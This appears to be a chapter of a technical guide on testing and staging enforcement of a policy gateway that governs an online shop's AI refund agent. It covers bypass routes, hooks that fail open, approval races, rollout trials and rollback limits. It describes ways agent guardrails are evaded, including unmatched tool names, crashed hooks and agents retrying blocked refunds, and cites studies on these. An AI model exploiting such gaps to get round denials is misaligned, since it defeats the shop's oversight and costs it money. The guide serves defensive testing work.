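To test enforcement, the shop has to enforce the rule for someone. It can start with a test customer, placing the orders itself and paying with its own card. It should repeat the two refunds below after every later change to the settings, including the change that extends the rule to real customers.

A *control case* is a planted call whose correct verdict is known. The first control case is a $620 refund on a test order without an approval. It passes if the gateway denies the call and the payment provider's own records contain no such refund. Shadow mode can't show that a denial stops the refund, because in shadow mode the refund goes through whatever the verdict is.

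The agent's reply alone can't establish whether an action took effect. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), which tests agents that work with patient records, includes two timeouts that look identical to the agent. In both, the system reports that the outcome is unknown, but in one it has already saved the change and in the other it has saved nothing. Someone has to check the records to tell them apart. If the payment provider sends refunds in batches, the shop should check again after the next batch.

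The gateway also has to refuse the call for the right reason. AWS's *Errors* lists separate errors for a denial by the policy engine, a caller without permission, a server fault and too many requests. The first two share the status code 403, so a tester who reads only the code could mistake a missing permission for a working rule. Jinno, in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, describes attaching a policy engine to an existing AgentCore gateway and at first mistaking the resulting server fault for a denial. The engine had failed to evaluate the request. A gateway in that state would block the $620 refund, but it would also block every legitimate refund.

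The second control case catches this. It is the same $620 refund with an approval on record, and it passes if the provider shows exactly one payment of $620. The two cases should differ only in the approval, so that nothing else can explain the different results. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses 48 such pairs to test a check on agents that set their own intermediate goals. All 48 permitted tasks finished. None of the 48 forbidden tasks did, because the check denied 43 and sent five back for a new authorisation. The permitted tasks were needed to distinguish this check from one that blocked everything.

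The shop should keep its list of planted refunds outside the gateway. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps a separate record of the faults it deliberately causes, one of which is a guardrail that records "pass" for a request that breaks the rules. If the guardrail's log were the only record of that request, nobody could find the error. A separate list also lets the shop leave the planted refunds out of its statistics.

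### Every route to the payment system

A shadow log contains only calls that reached the policy engine, so the dry run can't reveal routes that bypass the engine. For example, the shop might have a second agent for business customers, a nightly script that retries failed refunds, and a general code-execution tool that can read the payment key. The shop can find such routes by getting the payment provider's list of active keys and checking which programs hold each one.

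A check can also be installed on a route and not run. Claude Code lets users install *hooks*, small programs that run at fixed moments, such as before a tool call. An example in Anthropic's documentation blocks the command for deleting files. It runs only if the tool's name and the form of the command both match its settings, and otherwise the call proceeds. A script that deletes the same files wouldn't match. In the shop, a rule for a tool named "refund" might not cover one named "refund_partial".

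The tester sends both control cases, an unapproved refund and an approved one, through each route. The route passes if the unapproved refund is absent from the provider's records and the approved one appears once. If nobody needs the route, the shop can withdraw its key, and the route then passes if the provider rejects both refunds. The approved refund may fail on a route that worked for months. For example, AWS requires a session ID for rules that read history, which would stop an old script that doesn't send one.

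### When the policy engine doesn't answer

If the engine is down or slow, the gateway can stop the call (*fail closed*) or let it proceed (*fail open*). In shadow mode, the call normally proceeds either way, so a dry run may never use the setting that applies under enforcement.

By default, a hook that times out or crashes can let a call through. In a programming library for Claude Code documented on docs.rs, a hook that takes longer than 30 seconds counts as having allowed the call. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook blocks a call only if it exits with code 2. A program that crashes usually exits with code 1, and Claude Code then shows an error notice and continues.

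Failing closed makes a system less available, an effect that *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) measures in simulated attacks. When attackers forged the records the check relied on, 18.4% of the attacks succeeded if the system failed open and 1.3% if it failed closed, but failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. When attackers left records out instead, 7.7% succeeded under either setting, and failing closed still reduced availability by 11.5%. It is therefore worth testing whether failing closed stops more attacks for the type of failure in question. Qin and colleagues also chose to fail closed for their robots, but warn that halting can cause a failure when an action is urgent.

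The shop can use different settings for different tools. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes stopping high-risk actions and letting lower-risk ones proceed with a log entry and a notice to a person. Repeated timeouts would switch the whole system to a restricted mode. If the shop's calls are spread evenly, a ten-minute outage affects about 40 of them, two of which are refunds. Stopping only the refunds would cause little disruption, while stopping all 40 calls would interrupt many conversations that don't involve money.

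An engineer connects the test customer's gateway to a policy engine that never responds, and then to one that responds late or with unreadable text. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) lists such faults and requires the system to detect each one within a set number of steps and respond within a set number after that. The shop's test passes if neither control refund is paid, the order lookup still works and an alarm reaches someone within, say, a minute. After the engine recovers, the approved refund must go through exactly once, even if the agent has tried it three times.

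### Old settings and slow changes

Gateways often cache the policy so that they don't have to fetch it for every call, and the cached copy can be out of date. A shadow log with version numbers can reveal an outdated rule but not an outdated mode setting, because every server is in shadow mode during the dry run and an old copy of the setting matches the current one.

Suppose the shop's gateway runs on four servers and one misses the switch to enforcement. A single control refund would reach an up-to-date server three times out of four, and the test would pass. Even ten refunds spread at random would all miss the outdated server about 6% of the time. The engineer should send the unapproved refund to each server directly. The test passes if all four deny it and report the same rule revision and mode. Gateways may also store verdicts. To test for this, the engineer should have a supervisor approve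 a refund, let the gateway pay it, withdraw the approval and request an identical refund on a second test order, which the gateway must deny.

Next, the engineer cuts one server off from policy updates. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes that a server that has lost contact should deny every action once its copy of the policy reaches a maximum age. The paper acknowledges that this would let anyone who can block the connection stop all the agents. A shop can limit the harm by having the server deny only refunds. The test passes if the server raises an alarm when it loses contact and stops paying refunds when its copy reaches the maximum age.

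Even a change that reaches every server takes time, and AWS advises AgentCore customers not to expect an instant switch. To measure the delay, a tester can send the unapproved refund every five seconds, starting before the switch, and note when the last one is paid and the first one is denied. The test passes if the gap is within the shop's written limit and no refund is paid after the first denial. The gap hardly matters for ordinary traffic, since the rule would deny only about one refund every three hours. But it affects the other tests, because a control refund sent two seconds after the switch may fail only because of the delay.

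### A burst of calls

During the dry run, a gateway with a deadline forwards a call if the candidate rule hasn't returned a verdict in time, so the agent doesn't wait for a late verdict. Under enforcement, the agent has to wait, and a slow verdict can push the call past a time limit elsewhere. The agent may also retry a call that the gateway refuses. In the τ²-bench tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents attempted each blocked action about one and a half times on average.

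*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured this for a design in which an approval service issues single-use permissions that soon expire. With 16 workers in one client program and a limit of 100 milliseconds, almost none of the permissions were used in time. The services responded in about 30 to 40 milliseconds, but a typical request waited 342 milliseconds inside the client program, so measuring only the policy service would have missed the problem. When each worker ran in its own program, the wait fell to about 21 milliseconds and at least 95% of the permissions were used in time. The expired permissions failed safely because the service refused the writes.

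The shop averages four calls a minute, but the busiest minute in its log might have 40. A reasonable test sends 120 a minute, three times that peak, through the gateway to the payment provider's test system. These calls include 300 refunds that the rule must deny and 300 that it must allow. The test passes if the provider receives none of the refunds that must be denied and each of the others exactly once, and if every reply arrives within the gateway's deadline. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 300 attempts would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to 1% under that load.

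If a language model does the checking, a long conversation can overload it too. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) tests what happens when the policy text no longer fits into the space reserved for it. One system included as much of the policy as would fit, and it ran the model with part of the policy missing in all 48 cases. With a completeness check added, the system stopped in all 48. The shop's refund rule is ordinary code and doesn't have this problem, but a check for signs of fraud might. The shop should test such a check by placing the unapproved refund at the end of the longest conversation it allows.

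### A change between the check and the payment

A supervisor approves the $620 refund, discovers the $150 repayment from April a minute later and withdraws the approval. If the gateway has checked the call but not yet sent it, the money may still go out. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. The gap between checking and sending is short in shadow mode, because the gateway forwards each call at once. Under a rule that requires approval, a refund may wait in a queue for hours, so enforcement creates most of the risk.

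A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on this problem in agents. Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) examined 66 office and banking tasks and judged that a change between two steps could affect 56 of them. With GPT-4o, an older model, the gap between the two steps averaged 1.7 seconds. Combining the steps into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

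In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents. In one case, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed with at least one kind of change. The researchers propose checking just before each action whether the page has changed, which still leaves a gap of around a tenth of a second.

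Santos-Grueiro's study is the most useful for the shop because it deals with approvals. It includes LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, which can pause a call until a person approves it. Five models requested changes to support tickets, and the approval or the ticket changed before the call ran. LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes, although none was still authorised. The models couldn't have prevented this, because they had no turn between the change and the execution. In matched runs, LangChain had an added check that ran just before the tool, and it refused all 28 writes.

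The problem also occurs without any outside change. All five models bundled two writes that a person had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first write changed the ticket, so the second approval no longer applied, but LangChain carried out the second write anyway. In the shop, a supervisor might check an order's balance once and approve two refunds that together exceed what the customer paid.

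Santos-Grueiro also compared several defences for the case where approvals and tickets are in separate systems. Each combination in the table gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Defence | Approval withdrawn early | Approval withdrawn at the last moment | Another valid approval exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Write executes | Write executes | Write executes |
| Check that the ticket hasn't changed | Write executes | Write executes | Write executes |
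| Second look at the approval before the write | Stopped | Write executes | Write executes |
| One-time permission used up by the write itself | Stopped | Stopped | Write executes |

In the last column the write should execute, and every defence allowed it, so none blocked too much. Checking the approval a second time is still not enough, because the approval can change right after the check. The one-time permission works because the ticket service checks it and makes the change in a single step. Its drawback is that it stays valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. A shorter expiry time reduces that risk but, as the load test showed, causes more failures when traffic is heavy.

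A check can detect a change only in the facts it compares. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, generated 10,302 cases. In 4,403 of them, a change had made the action invalid. A check at the time of the proposal let all 4,403 through. A check at execution let through 61% of them if it compared only the action, 39% if it compared only the agent's authority and none if it compared everything on its list. All 5,899 valid actions went through. Shu designed both the check and the changes, so these rates should not be expected in production. The same mechanism let through 25% of a set of attacks by other researchers, some of which changed facts that weren't on its list.

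Stopping every call after any change would be simple but wasteful. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a system that faced changes in 20% of its transactions. The system completed 80.1% of its transactions when it stopped after every change, and 92.8% when it rechecked the affected ones against the new facts. The researchers saw no invalid results with rechecking, and the system's checks added 3.2 milliseconds on average.

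The shop needs at least three test cases here. An engineer adds a pause between the verdict and the payment so there is time to change something.

| What the tester does during the pause | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Withdraws the approval | No refund at the payment provider |
| Changes the call to a different order or a higher amount | No refund, because the approval was for something else |
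| Adds a note to the order | One refund of $620 |

The second case matters because an agent may execute something that the approval does not cover. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about three agent products, and in 12 of them the product executed something outside the approval, such as the same command with different arguments. The third case checks for excessive strictness. In the LangChain test, when an approval applied to the whole ticket, a change to a field that nobody had read was enough to cause a refusal.

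If the payment provider can't check the shop's approvals, the shop can route all refunds through a small program of its own. The program locks the approval record, reads it, makes the payment and releases the lock, so nobody can withdraw the approval halfway through.

### Returning to shadow mode

The shop should practise switching from enforcement back to logging before it needs to. Nobody has tried this yet, because during the dry run there was no enforcement to turn off. In AgentCore, an operator can set an active policy back to LOG_ONLY and keep observing its verdicts. This restores the mode but not the policy's earlier wording. If someone changed the limit from $500 to $400 when moving the rule to enforcement, the rule will keep logging verdicts based on the $400 limit, so the operator also needs the saved text of the old revision.

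The test needs the unapproved $620 refund and a second call that an older rule forbids, such as a refund on another customer's order. After the operator returns the new rule to shadow mode, the gateway must allow the first call and log it as a would-be denial, but still deny the second. If it allows both, the operator has probably switched the whole engine to logging. Someone who didn't write the rule should run the test from the written instructions, because the person on duty at night may never have seen the rule.

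The shop also has to decide whether to cancel refunds waiting for approval at that moment or leave them in the queue. The test passes if the payment provider's records show no duplicate refunds and every waiting customer appears on a list for the staff. The list should also include customers whose refunds the rule has already refused, since changing the mode doesn't pay them.

Returning to shadow mode is the right response when the rule denies too much. If the rule lets through refunds it should deny, the shop needs a rule that stops all refunds. AWS includes such an emergency policy in a sample for refund agents. A team that prepares one in AgentCore has to set it to LOG_ONLY when creating it, because new policies are active by default. To test the emergency rule, the operator activates it at a quiet hour and repeatedly sends the approved $620 refund until the gateway denies it. The time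 from activation to the first denial is how long a fraud could continue after someone decides to stop it.

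## Enforcing in stages and reading the results

Once the planted refunds have given the right results, the shop can start refusing real customers, but not all of them at once. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a policy engine for companies' agents and proposes introducing it in four stages.

| Stage | What the engine does | What the shop should know before it moves on |
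|---|---|---|
| Observe | Logs every action in one format, without verdicts | The log contains every kind of call the agent makes |
| Shadow | Computes verdicts, and reviewers examine those that differ from current practice | The labelled denials meet the criteria that the shop wrote in advance |
| Selective enforcement | Enforces narrow rules for well-understood actions and sends unclear ones to a person | A random comparison shows no unacceptable harm, and supervisors keep up with their queue |
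| Broad enforcement | Covers more kinds of action | Each further rule has gone through the earlier stages |

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues set conditions only for broad enforcement. By that stage, a team should understand which decisions would change, how much work reviewers will have and how to handle incidents. The other entries in the right-hand column are suggestions for the shop.

The sequence is a proposal, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues didn't take a live agent through its stages. They ran their engine on 60,000 synthetic cases, checked a running copy of the service, and compared its verdicts with those of two people on 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law.

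The scenarios do show why the queue matters. The two people would have allowed 80 of the 150 actions outright, but the engine sent 30 of those 80 to a reviewer. It allowed nothing that they would have stopped. If the shop's engine sent 1% of the 40,000 weekly calls to supervisors, the reviews would take about 33 hours a week at five minutes each. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded teams may bypass the engine or approve requests mechanically.

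*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes a similar path for automating repeated tasks. A shadow run comes first. A live comparison follows, on the grounds that "Production is the only reliable predictor of production." The last step is a person's permission.

### Random groups of customers

During selective enforcement, the shop can enforce the refund rule for a random 10% of customers and leave it in shadow mode for the rest. Because the customers are chosen at random, the two groups differ only by chance and in whether the rule is enforced.

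The shop should randomize by customer, not by call. If the gateway randomized each call separately, an agent that repeated a denied refund would get it through nine times out of ten, and the denial would look harmless. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes the same problem at the payments company Stripe, where people whose card is declined often try again. His solution is to allow or block the whole payment session. A refund customer may also return the next day in a new session, so the assignment should follow the customer across sessions. The analysis must then account for several sessions from the same person.

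Customers in one group can still affect customers in the other. If supervisors handle both groups' requests in one queue, a large number of requests from the enforced group delays everyone, and the comparison understates the harm enforcement does. A spending cap shared by both groups causes a similar problem.

The shop should record the following for both groups:

- the share of customers with a valid request who got what they were owed
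- sessions with a denial or a would-be denial
- repeated attempts at the same refund
- how long requests for approval waited, including those still open at the end
- improper refunds paid and legitimate ones refused

One measure isn't enough to judge enforcement. Among the first 94 participants in Yan's randomized experiment, people who set their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also completed slightly more of the required tasks, so someone who measured only completed tasks would have preferred the weaker protection.

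*ZeroGate* (2026), which sets out acceptance tests for such systems without reporting results, recommends deciding beforehand how long to observe and how to treat unfinished requests. Otherwise a team can make the average wait look shorter by leaving out the slowest requests. Some harm also becomes visible only later. Manapat allows about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute fraudulent payments, so a two-week trial may end long before anyone can count the improper refunds.

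### How many sessions the comparison needs

Suppose 5% of sessions fail without enforcement, and the shop wants to notice if enforcement raises that to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (in either direction) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, called the *power*. The standard formula for the number of sessions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

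where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% power. So

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

With 10% of its 10,000 weekly sessions under enforcement, the shop gets 1,000 enforced sessions a week and needs just over two weeks to collect enough. If it uses the whole comparison group, which is nine times as large, about 1,400 enforced sessions are enough, though two full weeks still cover the differences between weekdays better.

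This trial can detect a broad fault, such as a gateway that delays every call. Like a small random pilot, it can't detect harm from the refund rule itself. Even if all 40 affected sessions a week failed, the failure rate would rise by just 0.4 percentage points.

The shop should therefore compare only the affected sessions, meaning those with a first denial under enforcement and those that would have had one in the dry run. *Making Agents More Consistent* also restricts the comparison to the traffic that the change affects. If ten of the 40 first denials each week are false and the shop splits its customers evenly, each group gains about five legitimate customers a week. The shop needs about 29 customers in each group, or six weeks, to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share who get their money. With only 10% of customers under enforcement, it would need about five months.

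A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. A *non-inferiority* test checks whether the results rule out harm above a margin set in advance. With 2,200 sessions in each group and a failure rate of 5% in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to +1.3 percentage points, which rules out a two-point rise.

Managers will want to check the figures every day. If they run an ordinary 5% test on each of 14 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 20%. Sequential tests correct for this. *YEAST* (2024) compares several of them on 100,000 random splits of a retailer's customers, with the groups treated alike. Only one method, a version of the paper's own test, had a false-alarm rate between 4% and 5%.

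### When nobody can go without protection

The six-week comparison would cost the shop at least $72,000, because at 48 violations a week, the half of customers without enforcement would receive about 144 improper refunds. The shop is already losing money at that rate, and the money is its own, so the managers may decide that the answer is worth the cost.

They couldn't make that choice for someone else. If a rule prevents an agent from disclosing medical records, the people in an unprotected group bear the harm, and most of them don't know about the trial. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), on blocked payments at Meta, adds that regulation or the product itself often rules out an unprotected group. The same applies when a single call could do severe damage.

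A trial can instead compare two kinds of protection. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a design for bail decisions in which a judge decides every case and only the judge's access to an AI recommendation is randomized. The shop could deny flagged refunds in one group and have a supervisor check them before payment in the other. This would show which arrangement leaves more legitimate customers unpaid, but not how either compares with no protection.

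A team can also compare the weeks before and after the switch. *ZeroGate* recommends using the same mix of work in both periods, keeping shadow and enforced results apart, and recording every configuration change. Even so, a product recall in the second period could lead to more large refunds, which could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

Another option is to restart recorded sessions at the first action a gate would have denied. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENT-RISK* with an agent working in an isolated command-line environment and two gates that refused risky commands and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 sessions wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable. When they reran only the sessions that a gate would have interrupted, they reached the same decisions as in live runs and predicted the rate of harm to within 1.5 percentage points. The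 reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test, though they worked out the size of that test afterwards. The predictions were wrong when a test started with a clean version of a workspace that agents normally shared, and when the prompt told the agent about the gate.

### What a denial hides

If the shop refunds $620 for order 17, it may later find out whether the customer's claim was true, because the customer sends the item back and the warehouse sees whether it is broken. If the gateway denies the refund, the item may never come back, and the shop may never find out.

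*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this for bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with a known outcome aren't a random sample. D'Amour encountered the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right when it would have refused a loan that a loan officer had granted, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted.

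Enforcement therefore makes it easier for the shop to tighten the rule than to loosen it. The shop still pays unapproved refunds between $400 and $500, so it can examine their outcomes before lowering the limit to $400. To raise the limit to $700, it needs to know about the refunds between $500 and $700 that it has been denying. If there are 25 of these a week, outcomes alone can't show whether none, some or all of them are improper. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend collecting logs under the most permissive rule that is safe and replaying stricter rules on them.

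Manapat's example from Stripe shows how misleading the remaining cases can be. A year after the company's first fraud model went into production, a new model trained the same way performed much worse. Manapat attributes the decline mainly to the data, because the first model had blocked payments that the second needed to learn from, though criminals may also have adapted.

### Ways to find out about denied refunds

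People can review the denied refunds, as they did during the dry run, but now nobody will see the outcomes of these cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in predicting the recovery of neurological patients, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from observing the outcome. It evaluates cases with known outcomes separately from those that depend on experts' guesses. The shop can do the same, and it can also test its reviewers by giving them files of refunds it paid, without the warehouse's findings, and counting how often they judge the claim correctly.

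Appeals bring in facts that aren't in the file, such as a photo of the broken item, and give a wrongly refused customer a way to get paid. They are a poor measure of false denials because many customers don't appeal, and some who do are lying. If four of 12 wrongly refused customers appeal, a manager who counts successful appeals will miss the other eight. Calling a random sample of refused customers gives a less biased estimate.

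Simulating the denied action works when the question is technical. For example, an engineer can delete a file in a copy of the system and see which programs stop working. A simulated refund may show that the payment provider would have accepted only $470, but it can't show whether the item was broken.

The most direct method is to let through a random sample of the denied cases. In an invented example from Manapat, a company's fraud model would block 100,000 of a million payments. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would block, so the model would catch an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, so the recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

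Releasing every kind of case at the same rate wastes money on obvious frauds. Manapat prefers to release many payments close to the threshold and very few with high scores, within a monthly budget for losses. Each released payment is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of release, which makes the estimates unstable if some chances are tiny. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat found that a 90-day average jumped when such a payment entered or left it.

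The shop has only 40 sessions with a first denial each week, so releasing 5% would let through just two. It could concentrate on low-risk cases, such as refunds of up to $600 to people who have been customers for several years. If there are 15 of these cases a week and the gateway lets one in three through, the shop learns the outcomes of 60 in 12 weeks. If two in five of those released are improper, this costs about $1,100 a week. This approach provides no evidence about the other 25 weekly sessions, because none of them could be released. It also can't be used where the law forbids the action.

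Differences between supervisors can sometimes replace deliberate releases. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that lenient judges release defendants whom strict ones would detain. If the shop assigns requests to supervisors at random, the refunds that only lenient supervisors would approve show what the stricter ones refuse. This works only if the rule requires approval rather than denying requests outright.

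Tocker estimates the share of fraud among blocked payments without releasing any, by matching them with allowed payments that look equally risky. On a public set of card payments, with the 100 riskiest treated as blocked, the best method was off by about three percentage points on average. But in simulations where the model of fraud was slightly wrong, the 95% intervals from the better methods contained the true value only 72% to 76% of the time. Matching would be even harder for the shop, because under enforcement it pays no unapproved refunds above $500. The closest matches are smaller refunds, for which customers may have less reason to cheat.

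Even a random release doesn't show what would happen without the rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a policy in force can also change what people do. For example, customers who split their requests to stay below the limit won't appear among the denials.

### Reading a quiet period

If the rule is in force for everyone and a day passes without a denial, someone should investigate that same day. The shop expects denials in 40 sessions a week, or nearly six a day, and if those sessions arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is about 0.3%. For a rule that fires once a month, a week without denials means very little. In both cases precision is undefined for the period, because there are no denials to measure it on.

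Planting a refund that should be denied will show whether the gateway still denies it. If it does, the next step is to count the refunds above $500 that the agent proposed. If there were as many as usual and all had approvals, either supervisors are reviewing them in advance or someone is recording approvals without checking. If there were hardly any, the payment provider's records may show more refunds just below the limit, or refunds made through another program.

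A log with few denials can also mean that people have bypassed the rule. *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns that repeated false denials may lead users to switch off a guardrail or grant broader permissions. The shop should therefore check who changed permissions as well as how often the rule fired.

### Keeping the next rule in shadow mode

While the shop enforces the $500 rule, it can run a new version of the rule in shadow mode. Suppose the new version adds up all refunds for the same order, to catch a customer who asks for $310 twice. The log should again record each decision that the new version would change, and in which direction.

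Totals can hide these changes. If both versions deny 60 refunds a week, the new one may still deny 20 that the old one allowed and allow 20 that the old one denied. *Same Operation, Different Permission* therefore recommends comparing guardrails request by request.

Reviewers can check the new version's extra denials against real outcomes, but they have to rely on their own judgement for refunds it would newly allow. As in the first dry run, they can use the log to predict each session only up to the first call on which the two rules differ.

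If a session contains both an improper refund and a call that the new version would stop, the log also has to record which came first. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, omitting this order raised the upper limit on harm by a factor of up to 2.5, because harm that a gate would have prevented looked the same as harm that had already happened.

### When earlier evidence expires

A change to the agent or its surroundings usually invalidates some of the evidence, though rarely all of it.

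| Change | What the shop has to measure again | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent proposes forbidden refunds and how it reacts to a refusal | Verdicts on recorded calls |
| New or renamed tool | Whether the rule covers it, and the planted refunds | Labels on past refunds |
| New instructions to the agent | The number of denials and the agent's reactions | Verdicts on recorded calls |
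| New products, customers or fraud | Precision, false denials and missed violations | Tests of the gateway |
| New wording of the rule | Verdicts and error rates | Labels and recorded inputs |

*Making Agents More Consistent* treats a move to a new model as a demotion, because the earlier tests of behaviour no longer apply. After such a demotion, it's safer for the shop to keep its rule enforced and introduce the new model to a few customers at a time. Returning the rule to shadow mode would remove the protection just when the agent is least familiar.

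Zhao and colleagues point out that a supplier may, without notice, replace the model behind an unchanged name, or alter a tool or the software that runs the model. The shop can check for such changes by giving the agent the same 50 recorded openings every week and seeing whether its proposals change more than chance would explain.

An agent's instructions and tools change often in ordinary use. Pal and colleagues note that each change can require an update to the guardrail's description of what the agent is for. At Uber, they observe production traffic in shadow mode to find legitimate requests that the first description left out.

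Changes in traffic are harder to notice because they don't come with a release. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in Brazil's instant payments. When the mix of frauds shifted from that in the model's training data, the number of legitimate payments blocked each day rose by 5% under one policy and 14% under another. To detect such changes, the shop can label a small random sample of refunds every month and compare it with the sample from the dry run.

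### Limits for rolling back

The shop should set its limits before enforcement begins and, as *ZeroGate* recommends, name a person responsible for rollback. That person should be able to act alone, including at night. These limits are for full enforcement, so the shop has to recalculate the counts while the rule covers only 10% of customers.

| What happens | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway pays a planted refund without approval | Once | Activate the emergency rule that stops all refunds |
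| Sessions contain a denial | 15 in a day | Return the rule to shadow mode |
| Reviewers judge first denials to be false | 17 in a week | Return the rule to shadow mode |
| A legitimate refund waits for approval | Four working hours | Add supervisors, and return to shadow mode if the queue keeps growing |
| The share of failed sessions rises | An alarm from the sequential test | Return to shadow mode and look for a fault in the gateway |

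The two counts come from the shadow run. With 40 affected sessions a week arriving independently, a day with 15 or more would occur by chance about once in three years. If a quarter of first denials are false, as before, there is about a 1% chance that 17 or more of a week's 40 will be false. A faulty product could push both counts over the limit in an afternoon, which would be a good reason to roll back because many legitimate customers would need large refunds at once. The limit on false denials is useful only if reviewers read each day's denials by the next working day.

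Rolling back the rule lets through about seven improper refunds a day again, and much of the harm the rule caused remains. A customer who was refused $620 may have bought elsewhere or asked the bank to reverse the original payment. If the staff pay all the refused customers without checking for reversals, any customer whose payment was reversed gets the money twice. Customers who have learned to split their requests may keep doing so. Paying refused customers late also doesn't recover the missing evidence, since many will have thrown the broken item away.
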